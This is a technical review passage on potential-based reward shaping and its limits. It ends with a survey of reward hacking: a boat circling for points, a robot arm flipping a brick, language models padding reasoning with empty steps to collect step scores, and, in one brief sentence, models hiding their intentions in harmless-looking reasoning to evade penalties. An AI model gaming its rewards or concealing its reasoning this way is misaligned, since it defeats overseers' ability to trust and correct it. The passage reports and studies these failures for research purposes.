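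A designer who knew *V*\* would not need learning, so Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates of it in a grid world. The agent started in one corner of a square grid and had to reach the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. An attempted step toward the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal (counted in horizontal and vertical steps) divided by 0.8. A square 8 steps away had a potential of −10. They also tried half this potential to see the effect of a poorer estimate.

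In another version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which made five subgoals in total. With *n* subgoals complete, the potential was −*t*(5 − *n* − 0.5)/5, where *t* was an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. This potential starts at −0.9*t* and rises by 0.2*t* with each flag, and it doesn't use the flags' locations. A second potential used a more finely tuned estimate. The shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones, but these worlds were small and had simple geometry, so a sensible estimate of the remaining distance was easy to write down.

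### The potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the same benefit is available without shaping rewards. Q-learning keeps its estimates of the return in a table and corrects an entry after every step. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) added to every table entry for state *s*. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical corrections throughout learning.

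The first step on the track shows why. The learner with shaping starts with a table of zeros. Moving from 0 to 1 gives it −1 for the step and 3 from the potential, so its estimate was too low by 2. The other learner receives only −1, but its table starts with 3 for position 1 and 0 for position 0, so its estimate was also too low by 2. Because both learners make the same correction, their tables always differ by Φ(*s*), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by the differences between a state's entries, so the two learners also choose each action with the same probability.

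A potential is therefore a starting guess about which states are good, and experience eventually corrects it. The guess can change how quickly the agent learns and what it tries first, but not the goal. The effect on speed can be large in either direction. Wiewiora noted that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic values keep it polynomial if actions have predictable results. For a task small enough to fit in a table, he recommended filling the table with the potential instead of shaping. He thought shaping might still help in continuous tasks, where there is no table to fill.

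The equivalence breaks down if the potential changes during learning, as it does when a program learns the potential along with the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the agent can still settle on a policy before the potential settles, which researchers had thought impossible. The shaping reward only has to use each state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there. The amount added on arrival is then subtracted on departure, so the sum cancels as before.

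They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. A second version drew the potential from a range that grew with distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In both versions, the agent still learned the 41-step route over 1,000 episodes, though more slowly than without shaping.

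The guarantee is weaker with several learners. Potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko had two agents play a game in which matching choices earned a reward of 10 and mismatched choices earned −10, but the first agent could choose a safe reward of 5 instead. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With random shaping, they learned it more often.

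### Results on robots

According to Parr's slides, everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that most robotics work continued to use ordinary shaping rewards. The benchmark compared the two on a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards had only a marginal advantage in learning speed but were much less sensitive to their scale, which could spare an engineer days of adjusting it.

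Learning may be disappointingly slow partly because the potential is a poor match for the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the perfect potential, *V*\*. The agent learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or 1. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognize a good one, and if they start too low, the first poor action it tries may look better than everything it hasn't tried.

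The proposed fix is to add *b*/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except terminal ones, which raises the reward by *b* on each step that doesn't end the episode. In a task with a reward of −1 per step and estimates that start at 0, setting *b* = 1 cancels the −1 and lets the agent detect whether the potential rose or fell. In Mountain Car, a standard test where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, *b* = 1 gave the best policies. Of the values tried, only 0 and 1 solved the task reliably.

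But the constant also causes a problem when an episode ends. At γ = 0.95 and *b* = 1 it is −20, while the terminal potential has to stay at 0, so the agent gets about 20 points however the episode ends. Some of Müller and Kudenko's grid-world agents kept returning to a spot where the time limit had once stopped an episode. The best policy had not changed, and the agents would have found it with unlimited training, but 250,000 steps were not enough.

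The scale of the potential also affects learning. If the potential near the goal is larger than the goal's reward, the final step brings a net loss, and a learner whose estimates start at 0 will at first avoid it. Discounting can also turn a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 gives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, so that smaller improvements earn a positive shaping reward.

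### Potentials from pretrained models

Someone still has to supply the potential, and in 2026 two groups derived it from pretrained AI models. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. They gave it pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm and asked which picture was closer to a goal described in words. They then trained a smaller model on the answers and used its scores as the potential, keeping them below 1, the reward for reaching the goal.

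The labels were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across the seven tasks, when always choosing the same picture would have scored 49.5%. Shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks with better labels and helped slightly on the two where accuracy was no better than chance. On the button-pressing task, where the labels were 59% accurate, shaping beat a reward that people had designed by hand using information hidden from the agent. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned scores directly to the task reward. It did about as well as shaping on two of the five tasks but interfered with learning on the other three.

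Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with labels of known accuracy in a door-opening task. Labels that were at least 60% accurate made learning faster. When every label was wrong, the agent at first did worse than one without shaping, but it still learned the task and eventually did better. They suspect that even misdirected shaping made the agent explore more. These experiments all ran in simulation, but they support the main practical argument for potentials, which is that an error in the guidance slows training rather than teaching the agent the wrong behavior, as the same error in an ordinary reward can.

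*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to language-model agents in two simulated environments, one with household tasks and one with science tasks. A pretrained model judges how much of a task the agent has completed by comparing the agent's situation with milestones drawn from one successful example. Despite its name, the model does not predict what the world will do next. Across the seven models tested, the judge picked the more advanced of two situations 93% of the time and the right milestone 75% of the time.

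Zhao and colleagues turned these judgments into step-by-step rewards and compared them with the training method GRPO. In this study, GRPO scored each attempt only by its final outcome, relative to other attempts at the same task. Success rates rose in all six comparisons, by 3.13 to 8.33 percentage points. The largest gain was from 66.40% to 74.73%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these gains come without the 1999 guarantee. They calculate each potential difference with the discount γ but add the differences up with a smaller one, γρ, so the potentials along the way do not cancel and early progress counts for more. As a result, a failed attempt can score higher than a successful one. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an attempt that reaches a potential of 0.8 on its first step and then gets stuck until it fails has a return of 0.8. An attempt that makes no visible progress for two steps and completes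 the task on the third gets 1 for success and 1 for the rise in potential, both multiplied by 0.25, for a return of 0.5.

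## How agents exploit the rewards meant to guide them

Under Zhao and colleagues' rewards, an attempt that got stuck could score higher than one that succeeded, so a model might learn to make quick early progress and never finish. This would be specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies the literal objective but not what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a human example, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a learning system that gains reward through a flaw in how reward is defined or measured. It differs from instinctive drift, in which the misbehavior loses reward, as when the Brelands' pigs lost food by rooting.

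Amodei and colleagues discussed the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and Krakovna and colleagues published an extensive list of examples in 2020. Shaping rewards cause some of these failures, but agents can also exploit a flawed task reward when no shaping is used.

### A boat and a brick

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward them for progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would have raced well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than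 human players.

The boat circled like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, but here the flaw was in the task reward, which was the game's own score. OpenAI had not added a shaping reward. A potential-based one for progress around the course would have canceled out over each lap of the lagoon, so circling would still have scored more than racing.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues used shaping rewards to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The task reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the arm never learned the full task, so they added 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it. In one version, they also rewarded the arm for getting closer to each goal.

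During the design of these rewards, one agent learned to flip the brick over. The program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and this point presumably rose when the brick turned over. Here the flaw was in the added reward, since the task reward correctly gave nothing for a flipped brick.

Another agent held on to the brick and would not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. It had not learned to stack, even though stacking would have earned more shaped reward over the episode. The agent earned these rewards at every time step, and an episode lasted 150 steps. If placing the brick took five steps without reward, the agent would lose 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points. It would then earn 1 point per step instead of 0.25 and make up the loss in two steps.

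Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping rewards. They started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often began close to success. It learned from the task reward alone in a million steps, or less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots.

### What the theorem leaves open

The 1999 theorem guarantees that a shaping reward based on a potential does not change which behavior is best under the task reward. If Popov and colleagues had used their faulty grasping measure as a potential, the arm would have gained reward for flipping the brick but lost it again by the end of the episode. The theorem does not help when the task reward itself fails to match the designer's intention, because that intention is not part of the mathematics.

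The theorem also doesn't guarantee which policy an agent will find in limited training. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward for varied solutions when training a language model, in a form that preserves the optimal policy. The paper still warns that the model may pursue variety and neglect correctness, because varied answers to hard problems are much easier to produce than correct ones. It therefore caps the extra reward and gives it only for correct solutions.

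Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking makes the limits of the theorem more precise. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of policy π. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

One reward is hackable with respect to another if switching policies can improve the return under one and worsen it under the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it favors cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

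This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies throughout:

1. Suppose two rewards never disagree. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both.
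2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Take any third policy. Under each reward, it has the same return as one of these mixtures. Suppose it matches λ = 0.4 under the first reward and λ = 0.6 under the second.
4. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then better than the third policy under the first reward and worse under the second, so the rewards disagree after all.

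Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. The result still holds if the agent uses only nearly optimal policies.

Potential-based shaping meets this strict standard as long as the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. It then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the shaped reward ranks all policies as the task reward does. Shaping of this kind therefore cannot make a task reward more or less hackable. If the boat's score ranks two policies differently than the designer would, so will the shaped score.

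The definition also counts some harmless rewards as hackable. On the track from the previous section, a one-sided bonus of 1 point per forward step leaves going straight to the goal as the best policy. Suppose the agent can also wait in place. Waiting for three steps before going to the goal earns 4 points, while shuttling back and forth twice before going there earns 3. With the bonus, the totals become 7 and 8, so the order reverses and the rewards are hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimizing a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

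*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test that compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if training on the substitute reward leaves the agent with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this test, the one-sided bonus is harmless because the best policy with the bonus is also the best without it. The boat's behavior counts as reward hacking if the base policy is that of an ordinary player who finishes the race.

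### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A language model solving a math problem usually earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. Developers can give it more guidance with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every added reward of this kind gives a model something new to exploit.

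In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added a score for each reasoning step to the reward for a correct answer. Their model learned to write many short, useless steps, some containing only a word or an emoji. In one solution, the scoring model gave 0.98 to the first real step and 0.12 to a step that read "ready". A correct answer was worth 5 in the main experiments, so 42 steps at 0.12 would earn slightly more than solving the problem.

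Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The raw scores add up to 3.0, and ten more steps at 0.2 would raise the total to 5.0. With Delta, the four steps earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, for a total of 0.9, and the ten extra steps don't change that total. It stays equal to the first step's score because Delta leaves out the last step's score and both adds and subtracts every score in between.

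Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score from the current step's score, rather than the reverse. Its rewards add up to the score of the first step, which the model writes, while potential-based rewards add up to a term set by the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Delta therefore limits what the model can gain from step scores to 1 point, but it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

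The effect on accuracy was large for a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for raw scores comes from the first of five rounds of training, because accuracy fell badly in later rounds. The two remedies prevented this collapse, but together they raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over training with the answer reward alone. A more obvious remedy, penalizing each extra step, could still favor repetitive solutions over correct ones.

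Models can also exploit step scores by writing too little. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that some models add correct but unnecessary steps, while others use extremely few, and neither tactic makes the answers more accurate. The PURE method values a solution by its weakest step instead of the sum of its steps. In the example above, this value is 0.6, and adding steps that score 0.2 lowers it to 0.2. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), high-scoring steps then cannot make up for an error.

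*SHAPE* (2026) starts from potential-based shaping, using a potential that estimates how close a partial solution is to the answer. The paper reports better results on several benchmarks with less text. The method's discount depends on the length of the reasoning, though, while the 1999 theorem requires the task's own fixed discount.

Developers can also phase out the step rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools and gave it step rewards for good habits, such as inspecting the images and reflecting. After 30 updates, the reward for these habits kept rising while the reward for the finished work fell. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The model then averaged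 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for a model rewarded only for finished work. The early step rewards made little difference to the score, although they encouraged longer reasoning and more reflection.

Yang and colleagues describe research by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking steps.

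### Rescaling a learned reward

Some language-model researchers use "reward shaping" to mean changing the scale of an existing reward rather than adding a new one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from comparisons between answers and then scores answers from the language model being trained. These scores only estimate quality, and very high ones may reflect a weakness in the reward model.

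Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of limiting such scores. Their own method takes the score *r* of an answer, subtracts the score *r*_ref of a reference answer, and converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *r*_ref)).

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Scoring 2 points higher than the reference raises the reward to 0.88, 4 points higher to 0.98, and 8 points higher to almost 1. Increasing the lead from 0 to 2 points therefore adds 0.38 to the reward, while increasing it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the model gains little reward from extreme scores.

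Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and had another model compare its answers with those of the model they had started from. Gemma2-2B won 0.1% of these comparisons after training on the unmodified scores and 70.8% after training on the rescaled reward, by a measure that corrects for length. If the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, the bad answer still earns more after rescaling. Rescaling helped less with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse even without it. Rescaling also did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training, so its main benefit was more stable training.

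Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does add a reward, using a small neural network trained on a range of tasks to adjust the score of each answer. With it, a model trained by GRPO won 90.8% of its comparisons on a standard test, against 84.3% without it. Chu argues that the best policy stays the same because the potentials along an answer cancel. But the potential of the finished answer remains, and it depends on which answer the model chooses. The added reward can therefore change which answer is best, and this may even be why it helps. Grześ had found the same problem in episodes that can end in different states.

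### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the shaping rewards for other agents. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a Python reward function from a description of a small grid world. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

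Wang and colleagues treated such failures as bugs. They trained an agent briefly, measured its reward and its success separately, and sent the results back to the language model with a warning about the likely error. For example, a high reward with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning of reward hacking. This check catches the error that Urzelai and colleagues' robot trainers could miss if they looked only at the reward record. The model could then revise its reward function up to three times. The table gives the agents' success rates on three tasks.

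| Task | No shaping | First version | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The revisions made a large difference on the first two tasks, but on LavaGap the agent did best without shaping. Part of the improvement came from advice about common errors, which the language model could have received before writing the first version. When Wang and colleagues included that advice from the start, the gains from revision were smaller and less consistent. They tested three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On DoorKey, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first versions already led to 99.5% success.

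The automatic check also raised false alarms. Simulated running tasks have no success criterion, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. It reported reward hacking after every trial, and the language model removed rewards that had been helping. Wang and colleagues did not require the generated rewards to be potential-based, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply to those rewards.
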